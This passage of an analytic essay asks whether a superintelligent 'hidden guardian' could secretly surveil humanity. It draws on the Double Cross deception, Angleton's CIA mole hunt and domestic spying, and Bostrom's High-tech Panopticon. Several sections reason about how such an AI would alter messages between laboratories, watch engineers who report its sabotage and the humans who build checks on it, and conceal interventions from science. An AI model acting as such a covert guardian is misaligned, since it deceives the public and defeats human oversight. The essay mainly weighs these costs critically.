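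MI5 could be that sure because of Ultra, the intelligence Britain got from breaking high-grade German codes. Masterman was still writing only of "secret sources", but HistoryNet describes how the process worked. A double agent sent his report in a simple cipher to a station of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. The station re-encoded the report on an Enigma machine and radioed it to headquarters, and British codebreakers intercepted the radio message. Because MI5 had approved the original report, the codebreakers sometimes knew the message's contents before they had broken it, which helped them work out the code. By the end of 1941 the codebreaker Dilly Knox had broken the Abwehr's version of Enigma, and his section decrypted 140,000 Abwehr messages over the rest of the war. MI5 could see which reports the Abwehr passed on and what German commanders did about them, and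 then adjust the next report.

Two cases show how much MI5 depended on independent information about its agents. MI5 suspected that the Germans distrusted Brutus, a Polish agent, and hesitated to use him for the Normandy deception. Decrypts showed that the fear was unjustified, and he became one of the main agents in the plan. Hamlet, an Austrian businessman in Lisbon, looked even more promising because he belonged to the Abwehr. But MI5 had less independent information about him, doubted his motives and never made full use of him.

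Officers did have cruder indicators. The Germans tended to pay more to agents they trusted, and the questions they asked showed what they did not know. They never asked in detail about the artificial harbours the Allies were building for the invasion, so they had probably not heard of them. These clues might have justified small deceptions, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have risked the Normandy landings on them.

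### Few ways in and out

Masterman thought the British had been extraordinarily lucky, and doubted that they would be again. In early 1940 a German could still visit England to discuss the sale of a patent bandage. After France fell that June, the only legal ways in from the Continent were through Sweden and Portugal, so few people arrived. Officers could question them, and others could listen for illegal radios.

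Jan Willem Ter Braak, a German agent, took lodgings in Cambridge in November 1940 and lived there for about five months without being caught. He seems never to have made contact with Germany. When his money ran out, he killed himself in an air-raid shelter. MI5's failure to watch him apparently made no difference, because he could not get a message out.

So controlling a channel can replace watching the people who might use it, but the control involves another kind of surveillance. In the months before the Normandy landings, British censors checked civilian letters and telegrams, and the government banned foreign diplomats' sealed mail and coded telegrams. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* describes how the Foreign Office long resisted the ban because it feared that other countries would retaliate. This surveillance was shallower than the watch on Summer, but it reached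 anyone who sent a letter abroad.

Besides agents, the Germans had five other sources of information about Britain: aerial photographs, intercepted radio signals, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, and what they had known before 1940, which they could update from newspapers. The Normandy plan had to make the false evidence from several of these sources agree. Dummy landing craft gave aircraft something to photograph, and radio operators simulated the traffic of divisions that did not exist. In 1943 there had been too few operators to produce such traffic, and the committee doubted that agents could make the Germans believe in the false army without it.

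Even inside Britain, the officers assumed until well into the war that the Germans had other spies whom MI5 had not found and who might expose a false report. They had some reason to think so, because in 1940 the Germans had told one double agent to order late breakfasts at a London hotel and wait for a contact to approach him. MI5 therefore took precautions over every message and kept its lies small. Masterman later concluded that the other spies had not existed and that this caution had wasted opportunities. According to HistoryNet, the evidence did not persuade the British that they controlled the whole network until July 1942.

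A superintelligence might be better at estimating how many people it has missed, but it would still have to choose between looking for observers who may not exist and doing less than it safely could.

That certainty ended once the Allies had retaken France and Belgium and large numbers of people of many nationalities began to cross the Channel again. Masterman wrote that only a bold man would swear that no spies had come with them. He expected peacetime to be harder still, because the authorities cannot act on suspicion alone and people will not accept so much regimentation. A hidden guardian would always have to work in those conditions, with no war to justify censorship.

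### Doubts about Masterman's account

Masterman was not a neutral witness, because he was describing his own work and, as he says in his preface, hoped that publication would restore confidence in the secret services. The historian John Bryden, one of several whom Coldspur quotes, complains that readers accepted the book uncritically.

Some of the doubts concern Garbo's radio message of 9 June, which took just over two hours to send. British agents in occupied Europe had orders to stay on the air for less than five minutes, because a longer transmission gave the enemy time to find them. Several historians find it astonishing that the Germans did not wonder why nobody had arrested him. This could mean that the Abwehr was incompetent, or that some of its officers preferred not to know. Masterman observed that an Abwehr officer's income and prestige could depend on his agents, so the officer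 would go to great lengths to defend them. MI5 once deliberately made an agent blunder, to give the Germans a poor opinion of British methods, and the Germans went on trusting him.

This makes the deception less impressive, but does not suggest that it failed. It also limits the lesson for a hidden guardian, because the Abwehr had reasons to protect a false report, while a scientist can make a career by exposing one.

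David Kenyon, a historian of British codebreaking, objects instead that even if the Abwehr believed Garbo, this does not prove that the high command did, or that his reports changed German policy. But there is good evidence that the high command believed the story. A captured German map from May 1944 included the imaginary units among the British forces. On 9 June, Field Marshal Rommel refused to share his Normandy army's anxiety about Cherbourg, on the grounds that the supreme command expected a large landing further up the coast within days.

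It is much less clear how far Garbo was responsible. The Germans already feared an attack at Calais, and they were also receiving the false radio traffic. Masterman thought it pointless to ask which part of the plan had contributed most. He also conceded that in 1942 the Germans had largely deceived themselves about North Africa, because they did not think the Allies had enough ships. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books says the results of most clandestine work are almost impossible to quantify.

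The narrower claim, that MI5 controlled Germany's agents in Britain, has held up better. An American who had worked in wartime counterespionage wrote in the foreword to Masterman's book that the Allies checked German intelligence records after the war and found no reason to doubt this claim. *A Pioneering Experiment* (2014), an article in a CIA journal, also accepts that the programme neutralized German intelligence operations in Britain.

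But the Soviet Union also had spies in Britain. Andrew points out in *MI5 in World War II* that MI5 itself had recruited a Soviet agent, the art historian Anthony Blunt, in June 1940. He passed Moscow an enormous amount of intelligence while his colleagues were vetting everything sent to Berlin. In 1943 Moscow decided that the material was too good to be true and that Blunt must be part of a British deception, and it held that view until a few months before the Normandy landings.

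### When the adversary is all of science

A hidden guardian would need to control what scientists can learn about its interventions. Scientists get information from journals, private messages, conversations, students and their own instruments. Some of these sources would be easier for a superintelligence to control than the English Channel was during the war. If two laboratories communicate only by computer, the guardian could alter a message between them without hiring anyone.

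Instruments, however, give scientists independent confirmation. Masterman reports that British attempts at scientific and technical deception usually broke down, with at least one exception. For about four years the navy misled the Germans about the nets that protected merchant ships from torpedoes, and hid how the nets worked, which was by catching a torpedo by its tail. But the Germans could not test a British ship's nets in a laboratory, whereas a scientist who doubts a published result can often repeat the experiment.

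The British had a small version of this problem with Ostro, a German source in Spain or Portugal who claimed to have agents in England but made up his reports from rumour and guesswork. The Twenty Committee could not control him and feared that he might name Normandy as the invasion site by chance. Several schemes to get rid of him failed. Later in 1944, when double agents were sending false information about where flying bombs had landed, Ostro was reporting on the bombs too. The British plotted his claims on a map, worked out the average point of impact they implied, and adjusted the double agents' reports to move the average back to where they wanted it.

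This works only while the other sources are few. Suppose an enemy averages *k* controlled reports with *n* independent ones that are accurate on average, and the controllers want to move the result by a distance *s*. Each controlled report must then be wrong by

*s* × (*n* + *k*) / *k*.

To shift the average by 2 miles with 20 controlled reports and 10 independent ones, each false report has to be wrong by 3 miles, which the enemy might accept. With 2,000 independent reports, each has to be wrong by 202 miles, which nobody would believe. In a field with thousands of honest observers, a guardian would have to corrupt most of the observations themselves. It would also have to deal with people who guess correctly for bad reasons, as Ostro might have done and the novelist Leffingwell did about the bomb.

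People who wanted to help the British could also endanger the Double Cross System. By 1944 some Abwehr officers had decided that Germany would lose and were trying to change sides. Such an officer would naturally tell the British about the German spies he knew of in England. The Germans would then expect arrests, and if Garbo carried on as before, they would realize that the British controlled him. One officer, Johann Jebsen, stayed in Lisbon and told the British enough to have caught Garbo, had he been a real German spy. Early in May 1944 the British learned that the Germans had tricked Jebsen into leaving Portugal and taken him to Germany. MI5 had to shut down a group of agents connected with him, and could only hope that he would not reveal the rest before the invasion.

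A hidden guardian could run into the same difficulty with an engineer who discovers its sabotage and reports it to the police. She may want to protect the public as much as the guardian does, but she will expect an investigation and want to know why if none follows. The guardian would have to watch both her and the officer who took her statement.

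## The CIA mole hunt: how secret security widens its own scope

James Angleton, an American intelligence officer who served in London during the war, was one of the few outsiders who knew about the Double Cross System. From 1954 to 1974 he ran counterintelligence at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), where his job was to find and thwart foreign spies. He came to believe that the Soviet Union was deceiving America as thoroughly as Britain had deceived Germany, and he spent years looking for a mole, a Soviet agent inside the CIA.

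Royden (2011) explains in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* how the two beliefs were connected. Angleton reasoned that a Soviet deception would need a source of feedback, as the British had relied on decoded German messages, and that a mole in the CIA must be supplying it. Since he took the deception for granted, he was certain the mole existed. Masterman's committee had also feared spies who turned out not to exist, but it responded by keeping its lies small, whereas Angleton investigated his colleagues.

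### Golitsyn's leads

In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected in Helsinki. He knew of one Soviet agent connected with the CIA, called "Sasha", who had worked in Germany and whose surname he thought began with K and ended in "ski". When the CIA showed him a list of employees with Slavic names, he picked out Klibanski, the birth name of the CIA officer Peter Karlow. The FBI investigated Karlow and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway. The next year Golitsyn supplied more details, which pointed to Igor Orlov, who had once used the name Kopatskiy. Orlov had done contract work for the CIA in Germany and stopped in 1961.

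Early on, Golitsyn had said that the KGB had no agent in the CIA at the level of a country desk or above. But Angleton arranged for him to read the agency's files, and in October 1964 he named five employees as moles and said there might be 30. Except in Orlov's case, he based these accusations on the files and his general knowledge of KGB methods, not on specific information he had learned in the KGB.

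The CIA and the FBI opened a joint investigation in November, called HONETOL after J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, and Anatoliy Golitsyn. The FBI accepted the case against Orlov but rejected the others. It left within three months, and the CIA carried on alone.

According to Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders*, some 40 officers in the division that worked against the Soviet Union came under suspicion, and Angleton's staff seriously investigated 14 of them. The only grounds were that they were of Russian origin or that their names began with K. The agency's internal history, excerpted in CIA's *JFK Case* (2019), also counts more than 40 serving officers, and several hundred files on Americans outside the CIA, including the diplomat Averell Harriman and Henry Kissinger. The files consisted mostly of newspaper reports.

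Officers who believed Angleton's theory could still be accused. David Murphy, who headed the Soviet division, believed that the KGB was sending false defectors, and his division thought at least a dozen of its sources were fakes. Golitsyn accused Murphy too, apparently in part because Murphy had refused to show him some files.

The internal history distinguishes leads, which were descriptions of a possible spy, from suspects, the people who might fit them. There were very few leads but many suspects, because a description as vague as the one of Sasha could fit anyone who had served in Germany and had a matching initial. After Angleton left, a lawyer spent more than a year reading the HONETOL files and found nothing of merit in any of them.

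### The treatment of Nosenko

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, sold the CIA information in Geneva in June 1962 and defected in early 1964. He said the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, when Oswald lived in the Soviet Union. He also said he knew of no mole in the CIA. Golitsyn had predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, and he and Angleton decided Nosenko was one.

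In April 1964 the CIA gave Nosenko a lie-detector test. The examiner later said he had known beforehand that the test was meant to break Nosenko's story and that his superiors already considered Nosenko a fake. He accused Nosenko of lying in every answer, but later reviewers found no sign of deception in his answers to several key questions. Nosenko had lied about his rank and a few minor matters, but some of his other supposed lies were translators' mistakes. The CIA kept him in isolation and interrogated him for more than three years.

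It is unclear how much of this was Angleton's decision. Murphy's division was formally in charge of the case, and the agency's leaders approved the confinement. *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge, 2009) lists the story that Angleton ordered the confinement among claims that are not completely true or cannot be demonstrated. In October 1968 the CIA's Office of Security, which had taken over the case, concluded that Nosenko was genuine. He had provided information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of their agents or contacts.

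### When confirmation counts against a source

In 1976 John Hart, a former senior operations officer, wrote a long study of the case for the CIA. Officers who had seen the damage called Angleton's theory the "Monster Plot", and Hart used the name as his title. The CIA (2019) has since released the closing chapters. They describe a basic rule of intelligence work, which is to judge a source's claims by how far independent sources confirm them. The Monster Plot made this rule useless, because if every defector might be following the same Soviet script, none could independently confirm another.

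Nosenko suggested that the CIA try to recruit two of his friends, Soviet diplomats in New York and Paris. Both drank too much, had had marital problems and enjoyed living abroad, and the CIA had reliable reports from other sources that they might be open to an approach. Officers in the Soviet division took these reports, which would ordinarily have made Nosenko look more trustworthy, as a sign that the KGB was dangling the two men as bait. According to the study, the confirming information "weighed most heavily against them".

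The formula used earlier for Flerov's missing papers shows where this reasoning went wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks Nosenko is 50% likely to be genuine, and that a second source then supports his report. If the second source is independent, it might support a true report 60% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. The analyst should then be about 86% sure that Nosenko is genuine. But if the KGB controls the second source, that source can also support a false report 60% of the time. The fraction is then 1, and the analyst learns nothing from the support. If he thinks the KGB would arrange support for its own man 90% of the time, the fraction is two thirds, and his confidence should fall to 40%.

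So it can be rational to count confirmation against a source, but an analyst who does so must count a lack of confirmation in the source's favour. In the last case, silence from the second source should raise the analyst's confidence in Nosenko to 80%. The mole hunters instead held it against Nosenko both when other people supported him and when his story had inconsistencies or contradicted Golitsyn's. They treated any Soviet volunteer who vouched for him as another fake. They concluded that Golitsyn was the only KGB defector telling the truth because he was the only one who said Nosenko was a fake.

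This probably led them to miss a real spy. Cleveland Cram, a CIA officer who wrote a classified history of Angleton's staff, discusses the case in the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993). He thinks Golitsyn had confused Orlov with an American military officer in Germany who was also passing secrets to the KGB. Golitsyn and Nosenko had both provided leads to the officer, and comparing them would very likely have identified him, but nobody did so because Angleton's staff did not believe Nosenko. The British did combine the two men's information in the case of John Vassall, a spy in their Admiralty. A lead from Golitsyn had started a long search, and MI5 found Vassall quickly once it added what Nosenko knew.

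### Evidence that colleagues could not see

Angleton preferred talking to writing. His staff claimed to know of a terrible danger to America and its allies but never wrote a complete report on it. According to the CIA study, he showed all his evidence to only a few trusted followers and gave other people selected pieces. After he left, analysts could examine all of the evidence, and it did not support his main claims.

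The Intercept's *Wilderness of Mirrors* describes a memo by a CIA officer called Miles, who had once worked on proving the theory. Miles recalled that he and his colleagues often told critics of the theory that they had not seen all the information and so did not know what they were talking about. The critics usually had not seen it all, because Miles and his colleagues were withholding it from them.

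The secrecy also left Angleton's own staff less informed. By the time he left, the Soviet division had stopped telling his staff about its important cases. His staff, in turn, had not shared leads with the divisions in whose territory the agents were working. Those leads came from an FBI source who had supplied large quantities of Soviet military intelligence documents. Meanwhile Golitsyn, whom the agency had never given a psychological test, had boxes of classified papers at his farmhouse in New York State, including files on CIA officers.

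Most of the corrections came from people outside this small group. The FBI rejected four major cases the CIA brought to it. Leonard McCoy, an officer in the Soviet division, read the Nosenko material in 1965 and wrote a 31-page defence of him. Murphy dismissed it, so McCoy eventually went over his head to Richard Helms, the CIA's director. Six months later, Helms's deputy had the case transferred to the Office of Security. Hart's study largely clears Helms, because his subordinates had misled him. That seems generous, since Helms was one of the officials who had approved the confinement.

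Angleton eventually became a suspect. Clare Petty, who worked on his staff, looked for the mole for years without success and decided that it must be one of the hunters. He first suspected Angleton's deputy, next an officer in the Soviet division, and finally Angleton. Petty reasoned that nearly everything Angleton did seemed to harm American intelligence, so perhaps he was doing it on purpose. There was no evidence for this suspicion, which Petty had reached using Angleton's own methods.

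### Allies, letters and protesters

Angleton also pressed his suspicions on other countries. The Canadian police correctly believed they had a Soviet agent in their security service, and Angleton urged them to consult Golitsyn. Golitsyn read their files, wrote down three names and settled on Leslie James Bennett, a senior counterintelligence officer. Bennett passed a lie-detector test but lost his job in 1972. The Canadians later caught the real spy, and in 1993 their government cleared Bennett and compensated him. In Britain, two officers whom Golitsyn had impressed were among those who suspected Roger Hollis, a former head of MI5. The British government later said its reviews had found no evidence against Hollis.

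The investigations so far mostly concerned people with access to secrets, but the mail project also covered anyone else who wrote to the Soviet Union or received letters from there. The CIA began intercepting letters in New York in 1952, at first to learn what ordinary letters looked like so that its agents could hide secret writing in them. Angleton's staff took over the project and expanded it. In 1959 the team photographed about 50,000 envelopes a month and opened about 1,000 letters. Internal inspectors that year worried about the project's security but found nothing wrong with opening the mail, and thought it would be better to open more.

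According to Time's *Rocky's Probe*, eight employees looked at more than 2.3 million items in the project's last full year, photographed about 33,000 and opened about 8,700, or roughly one in 260. The surveillance was therefore broad but shallow for most people. The totals still became large over the years. The Church Committee's *Domestic CIA and FBI Mail Opening Programs* (1976), part of a Senate investigation, found that agents had opened and photographed more than 215,000 communications in a single programme.

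Operation CHAOS began in August 1967, after President Johnson pressed the CIA to find out whether foreign governments were behind racial unrest and protests at home. According to *Special Operations Group*, a chapter from the Rockefeller Commission's presidential inquiry into the CIA, the operation built up some 13,000 files in six years, including 7,200 on American citizens, and indexed the names of more than 300,000 people and organizations. One file concerned Grove Press, which had published a book by the British traitor Kim Philby. CIA analysts also clipped and filed reviews of a sexually explicit film the company had produced.

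CHAOS repeatedly found no significant foreign control of the protesters. Under both Johnson and Nixon, the White House responded by asking what the CIA had missed and what more it needed. The agency then added staff and agents to support its own negative conclusion. But each failed search should have made a conspiracy seem less likely. If each search independently had an even chance of finding a conspiracy if there was one, someone who initially thought a conspiracy 50% likely should think it 33% likely after one failure and 11% likely after three.

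Angleton and secrecy were not to blame for all of this. CHAOS formally belonged to Angleton's staff, but he had little to do with running it, and the pressure came from elected presidents. Its main purpose was also to watch for danger, even if the danger was exaggerated. Secrecy made it harder to stop. In 1972 the CIA's own inspectors were not allowed to see its files, and there is no sign that anyone asked the agency's chief lawyer whether it was legal. Still, more than 600 people inside the CIA had been briefed on it, and some objected. A memorandum recorded Helms's attitude that the operation could not stop just because some members of the organization disliked it.

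Outsiders could do more. In December 1974 the *New York Times* revealed the domestic spying. The CIA's director forced Angleton out, and Congress and the presidential commission investigated. The next summer the CIA found 114 pieces of other people's mail on top of a shelf. The Postmaster General sent them to the addressees with a letter that called the matter "a serious violation of your rights". Some addressees then wrote to the CIA to ask whether it had a file on them, which they had had no reason to ask before.

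### The real spies

Angleton had good reasons to suspect that the CIA had a mole. Philby, a close friend with whom he had shared secrets, fled to Moscow in 1963 after years of spying for the Soviet Union. Soviet agents had also reached senior positions in British and West German intelligence, and the KGB had caught two of the CIA's best sources in Moscow. Robarge thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the CIA was a victim too. But Angleton had only Golitsyn to guide the search, and no second source, human or technical, to check Golitsyn's claims against.

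Cram points out that one Czechoslovak and one Chinese agent penetrated the CIA under Angleton, and that the Czechoslovak service passed its material to the KGB. Angleton had concentrated so heavily on the Soviet Union that he largely ignored other countries' services. Helms was therefore not quite right when he later argued that it spoke well for Angleton that nobody had penetrated the agency in his time. Angleton may still have deterred or obstructed some Soviet recruitment, but there is no way to know how much.

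The best argument for suspicion came after Angleton left the CIA, when officers there regarded his methods as a disgrace. Aldrich Ames, who worked on Soviet counterintelligence at the agency, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. One of the men Ames betrayed was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had spied for America for many years. Angleton had always insisted that Polyakov was working for the KGB, but the Soviet authorities executed Polyakov.

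An agency that trusts its own staff too much can therefore get people killed. But the hunt for Sasha would not have led to Ames, who had neither a Russian background nor a name beginning with K. Part of the case against him came from bank records, which did not depend on any defector's word. Investigators compared his deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

### What would carry over to a superintelligence

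A superintelligence would avoid many of these mistakes. It would not mistranslate Russian or suspect people because of an initial. It would notice that it could not hold evidence against Nosenko both when it confirmed his story and when it contradicted it. It could also check many claims directly instead of relying on one defector, but it would have to look into more people's lives.

Even a guardian that reasoned well would not always stop looking. After ten failed searches of the kind described above, the chance of a conspiracy would be about one in a thousand. That is a good reason to close the file on a student protest, but a guardian could reasonably keep searching if the conspiracy might be building a superintelligence that would kill everyone. How long it continued would depend on how much it valued people's privacy, which is a question of values that greater intelligence does not settle.

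The loss of independent confirmation could also be a more serious problem for a guardian than it was for Angleton. The KGB could not actually script every defector and diplomat, but a rival AI might be able to forge messages, records and whole histories, so that several apparently separate sources all came from it. A guardian that feared this, whether open or hidden, would be right to trust confirmation less.

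Secrecy makes it harder for a guardian to correct its mistakes about people. The FBI, McCoy and the Office of Security could clear the CIA's suspects because they knew about the accusations and could examine the evidence. A hidden guardian has nobody who can do this. It could ask a copy of itself to review its list of suspects, but the copy would probably miss the same mistakes. A separately designed AI would be a better check, but any humans who built it would have to know what it was for, so the guardian would have to watch them too.

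An open guardian could publish its grounds for suspecting people while keeping its current suspects secret, and it could let an outside body reopen cases. That body might be slow, or the guardian might mislead it, as Angleton and Murphy misled their superiors. But the people the body cleared could at least learn what had happened to them and ask for redress. Karlow eventually received compensation through a special act of Congress.

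## Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance, and whether it could be run in secret

Angleton's staff were looking for a traitor among the CIA's own employees, but a guardian that wanted to stop any person on Earth from destroying a city would have to look among everybody. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes what that might take. A machine watches every human being all day, in great detail, and everyone knows about it. A hidden guardian would have to do the same work in secret.

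### A bomb made from glass and a battery

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

The atomic bomb was a grey ball because it needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In his "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but physicists would be unlikely to stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret.

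Suppose the American government banned nuclear research. It could not explain the ban in any detail. Physicists who had lost their jobs would guess at the reason, and some would guess correctly. Flerov inferred a secret bomb project from a gap in the journals, and a ban on a whole science would be a much bigger clue. A hidden guardian that closed down a field of research would prompt the same guessing, unless it did so too gradually for anyone to notice.

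The secret would eventually get out. Governments might then confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and pay informers, while people fled the cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, because law and order might collapse instead.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, a general form of this worry, is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people have a wide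 range of motives, so that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and universal surveillance is central to only one of them.

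| Vulnerability | Example | Would universal surveillance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Yes, and it may be the only general protection if the materials are everywhere |
| Type 2a: powerful actors gain by causing destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Not clearly. States mainly need a way to bind one another |
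| Type 2b: many people each gain by doing slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Usually not. The damage builds up slowly, and governments can penalize polluters afterwards |
| Type 0: a technology carries a risk that nobody has noticed | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Not much, because nobody intends any harm. More caution might help |

One exception is a mob Bostrom imagines, which kills everyone who refuses to join it. This is a Type 2b danger that might require close surveillance. Better surveillance might also make arms treaties easier to verify. But he points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at controlling their own people.

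The earlier example, a company that builds a rival superintelligence, is not clearly a Type 1 danger. In a note, Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a Type 2a problem, in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. If building a rival takes a large supply of advanced chips, a guardian would have only a few organizations to worry about. It would need to watch everybody only if a person could build a rival at home.

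### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom thinks states would need "preventive policing" against Type 1 dangers, monitoring people closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with the High-tech Panopticon, named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether the guard was looking at them.

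In Bostrom's proposal, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag encrypts what it records and uploads it continuously. AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the programs send the feed to a human "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police make an arrest only in the small fraction of cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

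The system has some protections for privacy. It blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI programs and people watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. The AI would send an anonymized version of a suspicious feed to 100 randomly chosen people, and the authorities would see the full version only if at least ten of them voted for an investigation. He also hopes for "structured transparency", which would release only the information a decision requires and would require several independent parties to give permission for the system to run.

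Even with these protections, the surveillance would be deeply intrusive as well as universal. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break anyone's encryption, because the cameras would capture whatever people typed and read.

Bostrom wrote that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He did not estimate that tags would cost that little. His arithmetic is roughly right. In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the bill would have been $1.08 trillion, or about 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and about 0.8 per cent after adjusting output for lower prices in poorer countries. By 2025 there were 8.2 billion people and world output was about $117 trillion, so the bill of $1.15 trillion would have been just under 1 per cent even at market exchange rates. Bostrom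 thought the system might save money, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce the need for police, courts and prisons.

Ball (2026) writes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the tools for observing people on an industrial scale are already in widespread use. In an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says governments have been able to record everybody's phone calls for decades, but needed a human analyst to read what any particular person had said. He thinks current AI could analyse what everybody says and writes, and so infer what they think of their government.

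### A reason in favour, and the replies to it

Both critics and admirers of Bostrom have presented the Panopticon as a recommendation. After his TED talk in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* ran the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor". Bostrom told *Cherwell* that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It argues that civilization would need very effective preventive policing and better global governance to have a *general* ability to survive black balls. He conceded that both carry "massive risks".

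The article supports what he says. Bostrom concludes that there is a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He warns that a despot could use the system to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use it to enforce its views, and that people who think everything is on the record may become bland and cautious. He leaves the overall balance undecided and suggests starting with narrower measures, such as better tracking of dangerous materials and background checks for people who work in certain laboratories.

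Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before building the system might leave too little time, because the warning could be as short as a few hours and the system would take years to build. One could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he quotes Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle, and dangerous if the wrong people gained control of it.

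In the Greenberg interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Bostrom says he chose the name "freedom tag" to stress how Orwellian the device is. His gut sympathies are with individuals who resist the state bureaucracy, but he is "more on the agnostic end" about what would make the future go best. He also compares the surveillance to life in a small village, where people know a great deal about one another, and says a world with similar knowledge might have no crime and fewer people who cheat one victim and then move on to the next. The comparison makes the Panopticon sound more benign than it is, because villagers can watch each other, as David Brin would want, whereas only officials can look through the tags.

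In a later interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (online by February 2026), he said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from making civilization vulnerable in this way. So he was not claiming that the emergency that might justify the Panopticon had arrived. He also named the use of AI to run totalitarian regimes as one of the risks to manage.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts much of Bostrom's framework but fears that if surveillance slides into totalitarianism, it will radicalize more people and enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the group who want to destroy civilization. That would make civilization more vulnerable still. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade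 the Earth.

A novel is weak evidence for this, and on Bostrom's assumptions the effect would have to be large to matter. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 dangers by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. By the same reasoning, doubling the residual would increase the risk only modestly, but multiplying it by a hundred would increase it much more. Secrecy might prevent resentment at first, since people do not resent a watcher they have never heard of, but they would have more to resent if they found out.

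Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people can recognize the dangerous ones and avoid them. He also defends Bostrom against some other critics by pointing out that the measures Bostrom discusses are meant to grow only in proportion to the threat.

A harder objection to answer is that governments are themselves among the most dangerous actors. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years, a larger share than Bostrom's 15 per cent, although in only one country. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that rulers today have some reason not to kill their own people on a huge scale, because it would provoke revolts and wreck the economy, and that an AI police force and robot workers could remove that restraint. He thinks such rulers would often have less to gain from killing too, but that is a weak safeguard.

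Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but finds parts of its definition problematic. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that such a black ball is extremely unlikely to turn up even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is, and he sees a range of positions between the two. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possible way to keep liberal institutions in a vulnerable world.

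Nielsen also shows how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight. Burning magnesium pulls oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the fire would keep spreading.

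On such a planet the Panopticon's programs would not flag a person with a spark, because nobody would have known to program them to. Once somebody understood the chemistry, the officers would have to be told what to look for, and any of them could pass it on. Byron Price's wartime list of words for editors to avoid carried the same risk. So even an open guardian could announce that it watched for dangerous chemistry, but could not say which chemistry.

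### Eight thousand dangerous people and eight million false alarms

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion.

Suppose the AI programs catch all of them and make a mistake about only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That would be impressive accuracy, but 0.1 per cent of 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is then

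8,200 / (8,200 + 8,200,000) ≈ 0.1%,

or about one in a thousand. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Here there would be a thousand. To get down to a hundred, the programs would have to be ten times more accurate about innocent people.

If the programs made that many mistakes every day, an open system could cope. An innocent person would hear from an officer about once every three years. If each call took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle a day's alarms, which is affordable in a system that costs over a trillion dollars a year. The citizen review would take many more people. Sending each of 8.2 million feeds to 100 people requires 820 million viewings a day, so one person in ten would have to watch a stranger every day.

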